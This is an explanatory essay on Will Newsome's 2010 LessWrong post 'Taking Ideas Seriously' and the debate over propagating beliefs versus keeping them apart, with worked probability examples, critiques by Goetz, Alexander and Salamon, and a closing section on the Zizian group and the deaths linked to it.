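# Will Newsome's "Taking Ideas Seriously" and the risks of acting on one's own reasoning

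## What the 2010 post argued

"Taking ideas seriously" is a phrase from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, for working out what a new belief implies for one's other beliefs and acting on the result. Will Newsome, a contributor, argued for the habit in 2010, and the rationalist community, the people and organisations that grew up around the forum, came to see it as a virtue. Some writers later blamed it for groups on the community's edges that ended in abuse, breakdown or violence, including the Zizians, a small group that press reports have linked to several deaths.

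Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 around a long series of his own essays, which readers call the Sequences. They deal mostly with how people misjudge evidence and how probability theory could help them do better. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that worked on the danger from machines more intelligent than people. The "singularity" is the point at which such machines, by improving themselves, would change the world faster than anyone could follow. Newsome was part of this circle, and his earlier post *Virtue Ethics for Consequentialists* opens with news of the latest intellectual fashion at the Institute's house for visiting fellows.

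### A web of beliefs

Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) was on the forum by 16 August 2010, when a comment under another post linked to it. Newsome asks readers to picture their beliefs as a web, something like a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a statement with a probability and each link records how probable one statement is if another is true or false. If the probability at one node changes, you can calculate what the probabilities at the connected nodes should be. For Newsome, taking an idea seriously means changing a belief and then passing on, or propagating, the change "accurately and completely" through the whole web around it.

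A simple example involves three beliefs, A, B and C. B has probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false, and C depends on B in the same way. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.2 should give B 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the same calculation for C gives about 0.31. Suppose a good argument then raises their probability for A to 0.8.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
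| After it, with propagation | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| After it, without propagation | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The person in the last row has accepted the argument and still thinks C is unlikely, even though their other beliefs now imply that C is more likely than not. They won't notice the inconsistency unless somebody asks them about A and C together.

Newsome doesn't spell out two further consequences of the arithmetic. First, each link passes on only 0.8 of the change it receives, so a rise of 0.6 in A becomes 0.48 in B, 0.38 in C, and about 0.06 after ten links. Second, a person who treats every "probably" as a "yes" will end up convinced of something whose probability should barely have changed. One commenter under the post put the point as a rule: "Don't take ideas seriously unless you can take uncertainty seriously."

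Influence also runs in both directions. If the person who gives A a probability of 0.8 then learned for certain that C was false, their probability for A should drop to about 0.47. So when A and C conflict, you know that some belief has to change, but you need further evidence to know which one.

Newsome calls the state of the person in the last row compartmentalization. Groups of beliefs drift apart from the main web, or several separate webs form, such as one for science and another for religion. Newsome thinks minds do this by default, describes it as "the ground state of your average scientist", and calls it dangerous. A commenter objected that the divisions are like the compartments that keep a holed warship afloat, and Anna Salamon took up this objection that September. Another user, in a thread titled *By the way, is there any reason for me to write articles*, saw two schools on LessWrong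 and named Newsome's post as the statement of the one opposed to compartments. This user, who belonged to the other school, considered Yudkowsky the typical member of Newsome's.

### The two models

Newsome holds up Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, as examples. He attributes their formidable thinking less to any particular technique than to a single well-connected web of beliefs, which let them see quickly which of the many things they knew bore on the question at hand. Newsome writes that when Yudkowsky first read about the singularity, he saw at once that it bore on everything else he believed, whereas almost anyone else would have thought it neat and gone off to study string theory. Newsome does not claim to have this gift by nature, but he is fairly sure that anyone who has absorbed the basics from the Sequences could pick it up and use it immediately.

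The fact that people found Yudkowsky and Vassar formidable is thin evidence that their conclusions were right. It shows only that they were impressive to talk to or read. A reader raised a similar objection in a comment thread that begins *Does anyone not have any problems with taking ideas seriously?* Newsome appears to have replied that, in his opinion, every long-term member of the Singularity Institute had the skill, while examples outside it were much rarer. The response was that the post could use more data, and that the pattern was no surprise, because anyone who seriously lacked the skill would probably never have become a long-term member. The Institute had attracted people who changed their lives because of an argument about the singularity. To learn whether the skill leads to truth, you would also have to count the people who took some other idea just as seriously and turned out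 to be mistaken.

### The definition

Newsome breaks the practice into five parts.

1. Check a new idea against your picture of the world, look for contradictions, revise what needs revising and propagate the revision.
2. Notice when an idea concerns something you have no picture of at all. Sketch one, then see what it does to the parts you had already filled in.
3. Don't accept or dismiss an idea on its surface features. Look for deep causes, and don't play "reference class tennis".
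4. Reason explicitly about why the idea might be right or wrong and what would follow in each case, and leave yourself "a line of retreat" in both directions.
5. Recognise when being right or wrong about an idea could make a drastic difference to expected utility, that is, to how good the outcomes are once you weight each by its probability.

Reference class tennis is an argument in which each side insists that the present case belongs to a different family of past cases. One side says the singularity is like earlier predictions of the apocalypse, and the other says it is like the industrial revolution. These exchanges tend to go nowhere, but they misuse the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases have turned out rather than by the details of its own argument. The outside view is one of the few checks available to somebody who can't find a fault in an argument. Newsome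 does not forbid it, though a reader could easily come away thinking that serious people don't look at track records.

A "line of retreat" is Yudkowsky's term for imagining beforehand how you would cope if the unwelcome answer were true, so that fear of it does not distort your reasoning. This part of the definition comes closest to being a safeguard, because it has the reader work out the case against the idea as well as the case for it.

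Newsome's best example of a full revision is losing a religion. He had never gone through this and rather envied those who had, imagining that it must be both terrifying and exhilarating. A reader who had gone through it replied that it was only terrifying. This reader had been used to treating their inner monologue as a conversation with God, and remembered sitting underprepared in a university exam, silently mouthing prayers out of habit, stopping, and then catching themselves doing it again. In this account, propagation can't be done all at once. You keep finding beliefs and habits that rested on the old belief, often only after they have caused some other problem, and you sometimes blame the old belief for something it didn't cause.

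### How much of it concerns action

Newsome asks readers to do very little in the five parts. Four concern what to believe and how to find out. The fifth brings in consequences, but only asks the reader to recognise where the stakes are high. Newsome introduces the technique as one of "epistemic rationality" (forming true beliefs) that bears on "instrumental rationality" (getting what you want). The conduct he describes is mostly more thinking. If a friend is going to have an operation, he reads up on whether it works and is safe. If the development of AI might destroy everyone he loves, he reads the literature on that too, and then, he writes, "I keep on researching."

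Newsome discusses action in full only near the end, where he describes an ideal. He complains that even people who build a career on an idea fail to see how it should move "in perfect alignment" with everything they do and believe. People who managed that "would be gods", he writes, and nobody is close. A commenter objected that nobody could be, because checking a large set of beliefs for consistency is computationally hopeless. The commenter recalled reading that the computing capacity of the entire universe would suffice for at most 138 propositions. But Newsome asks his readers to approximate the ideal, so showing that it is out of reach doesn't settle much. More importantly, the passage lacks the care of his five-part definition. He doesn't say here how sure you should be before you let a belief govern your conduct, or which actions deserve a higher bar because you can't take them back.

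Later definitions put more emphasis on action. Luise, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation), says taking an idea seriously has two parts. You update your whole belief network, even if that takes you somewhere weird, and then you act on it. By Luise's definition, someone who accepts that animals can suffer should update towards thinking veganism is good and then eat fewer animal products. Someone who doesn't do both hasn't taken the idea seriously. The definition applies only to ideas you already agree with, so it leaves out deciding whether an idea is true, which takes up a good part of Newsome's list.

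LessWrong's tag for posts on the subject defines taking ideas seriously as the skill or habit of noticing when a new idea should have major ramifications. According to the tag's description, this lets people act on the idea sooner, but makes them vulnerable to "convincing-but-wrong arguments" if they lack the skill to evaluate them. Newsome's post gives a different kind of warning.

### What to take seriously, and what it might cost

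Newsome wanted both society and LessWrong to take several ideas more seriously: existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and how to prevent them, molecular nanotechnology, the singularity, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and world economic collapse. He admitted he had not yet done justice to some others, including protection against bioterrorism, the effects of drugs, and ways of amplifying intelligence. He also named several he had been slow to take seriously: the cosmologist Max Tegmark's theory that there are many universes, electromagnetic pulse attacks (which can knock out electronics over a wide area), new kinds of decision theory, and the idea of taking ideas seriously.

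Newsome lists cryonics among the ideas everyone should take more seriously, but he also lists its irrationality *for him personally* among the things he had been slow to see. In a footnote he says that he ought to write up the reasons for people under 30 not to sign up, but that this would require a post on when to expect the singularity, which he really does not want to write. Nearly everything else on the list is either a catastrophe or a marvel, so it is easy to miss that taking an idea seriously could lead to rejecting it.

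Newsome illustrates the consequences of neglect with statisticians who play the lottery, scientists who speak of spirituality in reverent tones, and a world that gives almost no attention to pulse attacks. The example that mattered most on LessWrong was the AI researcher who fully accepts that no god is watching over the universe but still fails to see that a machine as capable as a human could be very dangerous. As in the toy case, the researcher accepts A but leaves C unchanged. This is a failure of propagation only if the links from A to C are as strong as Newsome thought. A researcher who had considered those links and found them weak would look the same to an observer.

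The fifth part of the definition creates a difficulty by drawing attention to ideas with enormous stakes even when they are improbable. One commenter suggested that Newsome was vulnerable to "time-wasting Doom memes". Newsome answered that he researched doom for at most six hours a day, and two on most days, and that he picked the dooms that seemed most probable. The commenter pointed out that anyone who felt obliged to examine every claim of alarming stakes would end up investigating religious threats of hell. Newsome partly agreed, and said he was willing to take Pascal's wager (the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God) "a little bit seriously".

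Late in the post, Newsome warns about risks to mental health. He writes that some ideas are "viruses that cause chaotic mutations in your web of beliefs", and that it is sometimes rational to leave one alone and move on. In a footnote, he changes a recitation popular on the forum from a resolution to believe whatever is true into one to believe whatever is useful. He explains in the comments that he had in mind a small number of readers who might take one too many ideas seriously, out of a "foolhardy desire to be completely 'rational'", and end up needlessly paranoid or depressed.

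A sceptical reader asked whether any true ideas predictably drove people mad, or whether this was a way to avoid changing one's mind. "X would make me insane or evil, therefore X is false", the reader argued, is just the sort of thought that would protect an existing belief. They had once expected to be crushed by discovering that the universe contains no ultimate justice, but were as happy as ever afterwards. As a middle course, someone else proposed assuming that any given idea is very unlikely to be harmful, and dropping the assumption only on outside evidence, such as the idea having harmed other people. A commenter also wrote that such harm had already happened to several people on LessWrong, but declined to name them. This is only an anonymous report, but it shows that people raised the worry in the first discussion of the post, years before any notorious case was linked to it.

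### One paragraph and a change of career

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, was the best-known person to follow the advice. In November 2011 he described on LessWrong how following it had gone. He quoted Newsome's definition and Newsome's compliment that Muehlhauser seemed to have "two copies of the Take Ideas Seriously gene".

Muehlhauser had been writing about the philosophy of religion when he came across a 1965 paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser wrote that the paragraph ran him over "like a train", because it followed from things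 he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, found no good ones, and accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept advancing. He already thought, from reading David Hume and the psychologist Joshua Greene, that an arbitrary AI would not share human values, so he concluded that the explosion could go very badly.

Muehlhauser then propagated the change through his other beliefs. He concluded that philosophy of religion was no longer worth his time, and that the best things he could do were to work on reducing the risk from AI or to earn money and give it to people who did. He spent a month reading nearly everything Yudkowsky had written, won a place as a visiting fellow at the Institute, quit his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley and got hired. Most of his story is about acting on beliefs, which Newsome's definition barely mentions. Muehlhauser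 also added that a change in one belief can spread to others only if they are already connected.

A commenter called XiXiDu asked how one paragraph of ordinary prose could convince Muehlhauser of something as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion, to the point of devoting his life to it. What evidence had already brought him so close to believing it? Another commenter, Giles, replied that "update" was the wrong word because the paragraph had supplied no new evidence. Giles compared it to a big sign pointing at an inconsistency in Muehlhauser's existing beliefs, and said that an honest mind can't turn back after noticing one.

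Giles's reply is correct but incomplete. If you hold the premises and have never drawn the conclusion, an argument can rightly move you a long way without giving you any new facts, just as the person in the last row of the table can get from 0.31 to 0.69 by doing a sum. But you can find an inconsistency without knowing how to fix it. Muehlhauser could have kept his doubts about the conclusion and trusted his premises less, and Giles conceded that he had not explained why his earlier beliefs implied an intelligence explosion so strongly. Another commenter warned that people can make their beliefs less accurate by forcing them to agree. Physicists keep both general relativity and quantum mechanics, which contradict each other, because each describes its own part of the world very well. Muehlhauser guarded against that kind of mistake by spending a week looking for counterarguments, which is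 more than many people would do but not very long for such a big decision.

XiXiDu's second worry was that nobody knows how far a given piece of news, such as a computer's victory in a quiz show, should shift the probability of disaster from AI. If you guess the size of each shift by intuition and then multiply, the result looks like calculation but is still guesswork, with more chances to go wrong. And if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny guessed probability yields a huge expected loss. Giles agreed that this last problem was unsolved, and thought the risk from AI lay in a grey area between problems that ordinary calculation can handle and problems of this kind.

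Newsome's post now opens with the line "I, the author, no longer endorse this post", without giving a reason or singling out any part of it. When a reader asked whether he had ever explained why, another linked to his post *Posts I repent of*. That post is dated 20 March 2012 in LessWrong's *Updated Beliefs (examples thereof)*, an index of posts by people who have changed their minds. Other users kept citing the original, most recently in February 2026. One of them wrote in the comments that they did not fully endorse the post either, but "VERY much" still endorsed taking ideas seriously.

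## The case for keeping some beliefs apart

Phil Goetz defended keeping beliefs in separate compartments in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), published on LessWrong the year before Newsome attacked the practice. Goetz noted that between a third and a half of Americans say the Bible is the word of God, but hardly any of them wear tassels, tie their money to themselves or stone adulterers. He argued that ideas spread somewhat like viruses, and that a culture which has lived with a dangerous idea for centuries develops "antibodies" to it, in the form of blind spots. People who grow up with a religion learn which parts to forget, explain away or wall off, usually without being told explicitly.

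The blind spots are often illogical, so a person who tries to be more logical may well remove them. If they remove the blind spot before the dangerous idea, they have corrected an error but become more likely to do something terrible.

Goetz's main evidence is religious converts, who tend to be more zealous than people born into the same faith. He grew up hearing missionaries describe converts in remote places who had just read the Bible for the first time. Some refused to learn from female missionaries, some insisted on following the Old Testament commandments, and some expected God to cure their diseases. Goetz and the other listeners would laugh a little, though the converts had only taken the Bible literally.

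The first comment under the post offers a simpler explanation. Changing religion as an adult is a radical step that takes some zeal, so people who convert tend to be zealous already. This probably accounts for much of the difference, but it explains less well why the converts chose the practices they did. They could have shown their zeal by imitating the most devout missionary in the village. Instead, they went back to laws that the missionaries themselves ignored.

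Another commenter pointed out that the Catholic Church ignores those laws because it teaches that the death and resurrection of Jesus freed Christians from them. So at least some of Goetz's blind spots are doctrines supported by an argument. A convert who hadn't yet heard that argument needed more reasoning.

Goetz also suggests that radical Islam is really Westernized Islam, the work of people who picked up the habit of "seeking logical closure over beliefs" and applied it to the Koran. He says that of 75 Muslim terrorists in one count, over half had gone to a Western college and only 9% had attended religious schools. This is weak evidence, because people who carry out attacks abroad need money, languages and passports, and so do people who study abroad. The count also leaves out everyone who took the same courses and didn't become a terrorist.

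Goetz's example from American history raises a harder problem. Americans professed that all people are equal, but for a long time their blind spots let them keep slaves and deny women the vote. The people who took the idea seriously were right, so you can't tell which to drop just because an idea clashes with a habit of ignoring it. As rules of thumb, Goetz suggests being careful when you find yourself departing from everyone around you (though he thinks most people already overdo this), treating your own revulsion at a conclusion as a warning, and remembering that it could happen to you.

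### Watertight compartments

The commenter who compared the mind to a warship, apparently a user called rwallace, gave Michael Behe as an example. Behe, a professional biochemist, argued in *Darwin's Black Box* that gradual evolution could not have produced the molecular machinery of cells. The commenter thought the book was careful and well researched, yet found he could refute every argument in it from his armchair in five minutes. He thought Behe had let his religion into his biochemistry, and would have avoided "a gross professional error" if he had said "I have faith in God" and kept that apart from his work. The commenter argued that everyone holds at least one bad idea that would do damage if they took it seriously, and he named the singularity, Newsome's main example, as one.

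Other readers drew the opposite lesson from Behe. One thought he still kept his beliefs partly apart, because he let his faith influence his science but never the reverse. Another called him a cherry-picked example, because most scientists who combined their faith and their science stopped believing that God created the animals.

There was also a dispute about why minds have compartments. The warship comparison suggests that they have them because compartments are safe, but evolution may never have built the connections. An animal that acts well enough without comparing its beliefs about the weather with its beliefs about its relatives gains little from connecting them. In that case, the existence of compartments is not evidence that they protect anybody. They might still do so by accident, depending on how often people's ideas are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones do.

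Keeping beliefs apart can also prevent corrections. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017), a later LessWrong post, restates Goetz's worry in terms of logic. Once you accept that P implies Q, a mistake about P becomes a mistake about Q as well. A reader replied that if Q turns out to be false, you have to go back and check P. Someone who keeps the two apart won't do that, and so keeps the mistake. The author answered that there is also the question of which beliefs should be connected. A badly chosen link can lead to error even when both beliefs started out fine.

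### What a wrong idea costs

In the same example, suppose the argument that raised A from 0.2 to 0.8 was a bad one, and A should have stayed at 0.2. The person who propagated the change now gives C a probability of 0.69. If somebody offers them an even bet of 10 that C is true, they calculate its expected value as 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 10, or about +3.8. But C's probability should be 0.31, so the expected value is about −3.8. The compartmentalized thinker accepted the same bad argument about A but still gives C 0.31, so they turn the bet down and lose nothing.

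If the argument was good, the propagator takes a bet worth 3.8 and the compartmentalized thinker misses it. So with equal stakes, propagation is better on average if more than half of the arguments that convince you are sound.

Somebody who knew their own record could do better than either of them. If half of the arguments that seem this good to them turn out to be bad, they should put A at 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. C is then 0.5 too, and the bet is worth nothing. This is what the commenter who wanted people to take uncertainty seriously was asking for. The commenter also asked how confident you are in a belief, and how confident you are in that estimate. The commenter thought that people guess too high on both, and that refusing to take ideas seriously is too broad a countermeasure but "better than nothing if you need it."

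The size of the possible loss also matters. If you could win 10 or lose 40 by betting on C, the probability of C would have to be above 0.8 for the bet to be worth taking, and even the person who fully believed the argument should decline. Another reader made a similar point about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The reader argued that you can think this interpretation likely and still keep your ordinary morality until someone works out a good moral theory to go with it, because a hasty theory will probably be wrong and could lead to rash actions.

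Inconsistency can also be exploited, though. One defender of Newsome wrote that if you keep your politics apart from your logic, another person can get either of two actions out of you by presenting the same situation in political or in logical terms. The compartmentalized thinker is vulnerable in this way. They give C a probability of 0.31, so they would sell a ticket for 3.1 that pays 10 if C is true. But they also give A a probability of 0.8 and accept the links from A to C, so they would pay 6.9 for an equivalent set of bets on A and the links. Anyone who noticed could make both trades with them and gain 3.8 whatever happened.

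Long arguments are another source of error. If each step in an argument has a 0.9 chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that every step is right is 0.53 for six steps and 0.35 for ten. Someone who finds each of the ten steps convincing may not notice that the argument probably contains a mistake. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason, so its probability can be higher than these figures, but a person who has no other reason to believe it shouldn't rely on that.

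### How consistent anyone can be

A LessWrong user, apparently taw, divided the forum into two schools. Taw linked keeping beliefs in compartments to the outside view and reasoning from experience, and Newsome's position to reasoning from theory. Taw saw little hope of agreement, because arguments that convinced one side seemed like nonsense to the other. Taw also thought that taking ideas too seriously had a mostly horrible track record, and that this was a reason not to take the outside view too seriously either.

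Taw then made the stronger claim that complete consistency is impossible even in theory. The argument concerned a mind that follows one rule: if A makes B certain, and B makes C certain, then A makes C certain. If the mind could apply this rule without error to chains of any length, taw argued, it could solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing had proved that no program can do that. So any real reasoner must either answer "I don't know" to some questions or contradict itself somewhere. Taw's example was the unproved Riemann hypothesis. A perfectly consistent reasoner couldn't give it a probability of 50%, because the axioms of mathematics already settle it.

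Another user replied that a perfect reasoner would know every logical consequence of its beliefs, that everyone already knew this was impossible, and that it was no cause for concern. Taw did overstate the mathematics. Perfectly consistent probability assignments exist mathematically, but no program can compute one that respects the axioms of arithmetic.

The practical limits begin much earlier than that. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The chain from A to B to C is easy, but big networks are difficult when many paths connect the same beliefs, as they surely do in a person's mind. So neither human brains nor any computer anyone knows how to build can meet Newsome's standard of "accurately and completely".

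Later work gives less support to Taw's further claim that no approximation is of much use. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and revises them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. On any given day the prices may contradict one another, and they become consistent only in the limit of unlimited time. The program is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reasoner can be inconsistent at every moment and still improve in a well-defined way. It can also reasonably give an unproved statement a probability of 50%.

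Everybody keeps some beliefs apart, so the useful question is which ones to bring together. A reply to taw gives an example from the history of science. Physicists once calculated that the sun could be no more than 20 million years old, while geologists had evidence that the earth was at least 300 million. People who compared the two figures could see that something was wrong. The physicists turned out to be mistaken, because they did not know about nuclear fusion. Scientists gained a lot by noticing the contradiction, but they would have been misled if they had immediately sided with physics because it was the more prestigious field.

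### Epistemic learned helplessness

The most influential argument against Newsome's advice came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. A friend had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if you don't like it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this would be "the worst idea ever." He explained why in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he reposted with slight edits on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019. The title borrows the term "learned helplessness" from psychology, where it describes animals that stop trying to escape electric shocks after experiencing shocks they could not escape.

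The argument begins with differences in debating skill. Alexander thinks he could out-argue most uneducated people on most topics, whether or not he was right, and that experts could do the same to him. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals, then the replies to those rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other cranks. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the earth's orbit, so at least some of the arguments that had seemed to him practically proven must be false.

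Alexander concludes from this that a convincing argument in such a field is no evidence at all. If his premise is right, this follows from Bayes' theorem. How far an argument should move you depends on how much more often you would find it convincing if its conclusion were true than if it were false. If you would find it convincing equally often, your probability shouldn't change. If you would find it convincing twice as often, a belief at 0.2 should rise to 0.33. For a rise from 0.2 to 0.8, like A's, it would have to be sixteen times as often. Someone convinced by nine in ten arguments for true claims would then have to be convinced by fewer than 6% of the arguments for false ones. Alexander's reading of the cranks was a rough test of how often false arguments convince him, and they convinced him more often than that.

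Alexander argues that politicians, salesmen and smooth-talking lovers could talk most people into anything on most subjects, so these people refuse to let anybody convince them of something that sounds weird. He thinks they are right to refuse. He writes that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, or at least the last skill they should learn, after they have learned to tell which ideas are correct.

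The people best at taking ideas seriously are very clever. Alexander suggests that this may be because the habit would be "immediately disastrous" for anyone else, and not, as Newsome's readers might assume, because it takes cleverness to overcome the natural tendency against it. On his account, other people have been hurt by bad arguments and given up the habit. Even the cleverest people he knows hold back. He has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, but he has never met anybody who lives by it.

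Alexander gives no data for the 99%, and the figure seems inconsistent with his own habits. He says he trusts his reason in most cases, and stops trusting it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. That narrower rule is much easier to defend. It still requires him to trust someone else's judgement, and he chooses professors of archaeology and, in medicine, the institutes that review the studies. In a passage he cut from the repost, he admitted that *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, an attack on mainstream nutrition science, had frightened him because he couldn't tell whether it was another Velikovsky or whether the experts were unreliable.

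The first reader to reply said that judging odd claims was "not actually that hard". This reader checked the arithmetic and whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, distrusted claims that needed five things to be true at once, and had read racists and homeopaths without being persuaded. Someone answered that they knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as self-assured and believed global warming was a hoax. Another reader thought that in the dispute over creationism, at least, it eventually becomes clear who is right. Alexander replied that creationism is a special case because experts have answered it point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistorians.

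In a LessWrong thread titled *Yvain's blog: Epistemic learned helplessness*, one reader objected to calling it a "skill" to be moved to action by ideas, and wrote that the existing word for this is gullibility. Another added that people known to be persuadable tend to attract "unsavory characters", so the arguments they hear are worse than average. The original essay had said that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning, aimed to find or create people who believe what someone has proved to them. A defender of the center said its purpose was to make people better at telling good ideas from bad, which includes asking what incentives a skilled arguer has.

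Alexander concedes that people who never develop this helplessness, though more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Someone who applied his rule everywhere would learn nothing from people who disagreed with them, since people mostly express disagreement through arguments. In a later LessWrong exchange, one user complained that the attitude had spread from the fields where it belongs to everything else, so that people working on hard technical problems, such as how to make AI safe, could no longer follow a thought to its end without stopping to multiply the probabilities of their assumptions. The reply was that you can explore an idea in detail without believing it. That seems right, and it removes much of the conflict, because Newsome mostly asked for exploration.

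### Salamon's answer

Anna Salamon, who later helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality, had tried to reconcile the two sides two months after Newsome's post. Her *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010) calls the view that we act more sensibly if we don't think further "Ostrich Theory", and cites Goetz's post as an example. But she grants most of his evidence. Explicit reasoning, she writes, is "often nuts". Her examples include early Communists, the bomber Ted Kaczynski, and friends so strict about literal honesty that they wouldn't click "I agree" on a video game. In her view, Kaczynski's beliefs were only an ordinary amount of crazy, but he was unusual in acting on them. Most people's theories do little harm because they hardly affect what people do.

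In a footnote, Salamon says she "stole" many of these points, especially those about reasoning being nuts, from Michael Vassar, who was also one of Newsome's two models of taking ideas seriously.

Some readers doubted the diagnosis. One pointed out that people who keep kosher or die in religious wars put ideals above personal gain, which is different from putting reasoning above instinct. Vassar, it appears, replied that people do die in religious wars because of abnormally explicit reasoning. Another reader suspected that followers of the Nazis mainly enjoyed feeling superior and that the reasoning came afterwards. If so, better reasoning would have helped them little.

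Salamon's remedy is to treat your own reasoning like a friend who is often wrong. The friend's advice can hurt you until you know their limits, but after that you can listen to all of it. She proposes five skills for getting to that point.

The first is to recognise when habits and customs are likely to work better than a plan reasoned out from scratch, and to judge by results. A practice may be sound even if the people who follow it can't justify it. Judging by results relies on track records, which Newsome's remark about reference class tennis seemed to dismiss. The second is to plan for mistakes. People overestimate the chance that every part of a long argument is right, so Salamon wants them to approach a question from several directions, look for errors as if their lives depended on it, and build alternatives into their plans.

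Her third skill addresses the problem Alexander had with Velikovsky, more than two years before he described it. If your beliefs swing with whatever you read last, you are giving extra weight to the arguments in front of you. If you can predict that reading a school of thought's books would move you towards its views, you should already have moved, because you know the books exist. A reader objected that enough immersion in any subject would change their beliefs, whether or not its claims were true. Someone else had spent years studying Scientology to oppose it, and knew the jargon so well that some former members refused to believe he had never joined. He was no closer to joining, though he had started out as an opponent.

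The fourth and fifth skills make Goetz's advice about feelings more exact. Salamon asks people to compare what they believe in the abstract with what they concretely expect, as when an advocate of communism gets a sinking feeling on a tour of Stalin's Russia. Either may be wrong, so each should be checked against the other. She also wants people to let their ordinary motives set some of their priorities. Many people announce a goal that isn't really theirs, such as the abolition of all suffering, and then end up pushed into actions they dread. Someone thoroughly confused about the foundations of ethics will still want to pull a baby off a train track, and Salamon thinks they should hold on to that impulse.

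All five depend on being able to hear a bad argument and give it only the weight it deserves. In another footnote, Salamon reports the objection that studies have found people can't do this. She replies that keeping explicit track of when a friend or a theory has been right "should at least help."

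## Whether beliefs or group pressure led some groups to harm

In 2010 Salamon's worst examples of explicit reasoning, such as Ted Kaczynski, came from outside the rationalist community. The community later had examples of its own. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have hurt nobody, but others, most famously the Zizians, left people traumatised.

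People who knew these groups disagree about why members did harm. Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with such groups, mostly heard that members did it because they believed what they said they believed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks members mainly wanted to belong and competed to prove their devotion. The habit Newsome recommended is part of the cause if Brennan's interviewees are right, but if Habryka is right, the same people might have gone to extremes for some other set of ideas.

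### The Zizians and the six deaths

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota, who set out her ideas on a blog. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering Her Parents* (Barmann, 2026) describes the six deaths that reporters link to the group.

| Date | Who died | What happened, or allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an alleged member | Curtis Lind, the group's landlord in California, shot her while tenants allegedly attacked him with knives and a sword |
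| December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | They died of gunshot wounds at home in Pennsylvania; prosecutors accuse their daughter Michelle |
| January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder allegedly stabbed Lind, the main witness to the 2022 attack |
| January 2025 | A US border patrol agent | The agent died in a shootout in Vermont; prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut |
| January 2025 | Ophelia Bauckholt, a friend of the group | She died in the same shootout |

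Two of the six people who died were the group's own associates. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew some of the Zizians, also connects two earlier suicides with the group in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Including them would bring the total to eight deaths.

Some of what Brennan and Habryka are trying to explain is still only alleged, because the courts have not settled who was responsible. In June 2026, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with two counts of first-degree murder (Keays, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, 2026). The prosecutor was certain that she had arranged the deaths but didn't know who had helped her. Zajko had written the year before, "I didn't murder my parents." Youngblut could face the death penalty. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the shootout (Keays, *'Substantial concerns'*,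 2026), and her case had its first hearing in more than a year in September 2026 (Keays, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*, 2026). In November, LaSota was preparing to represent herself against federal gun charges (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

### What Brennan heard

Many academics who study abusive groups treat the beliefs as secondary. In their view, leaders control people through threats, isolation and lack of sleep, and use the doctrine as an excuse. Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that their own groups were different. They said isolation made things worse, but they considered the beliefs the core reason for the harm.

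In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) according to which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. Brennan doesn't set out the reasoning, but the usual argument for such a policy is that people threaten those they expect to give in. If everyone can predict that you will fight whatever the consequences, they gain nothing by threatening you, and you should rarely have to fight.

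Suppose giving in to a threat causes 10 units of harm and fighting causes 100. Someone who faces twenty threats and always gives in suffers 200. Someone who always fights, and whose reputation prevents nineteen of those threats, suffers 100. But always fighting is better only if it prevents more than nine in ten threats. A landlord with an eviction notice or a police officer at a traffic stop probably hasn't heard of the policy and would act the same way if they had. If all twenty threats still come, always fighting causes 2,000 units of harm. A person could follow the rest of the argument correctly, wrongly assume that the policy deters threats, and end up in a gunfight without having deterred anyone.

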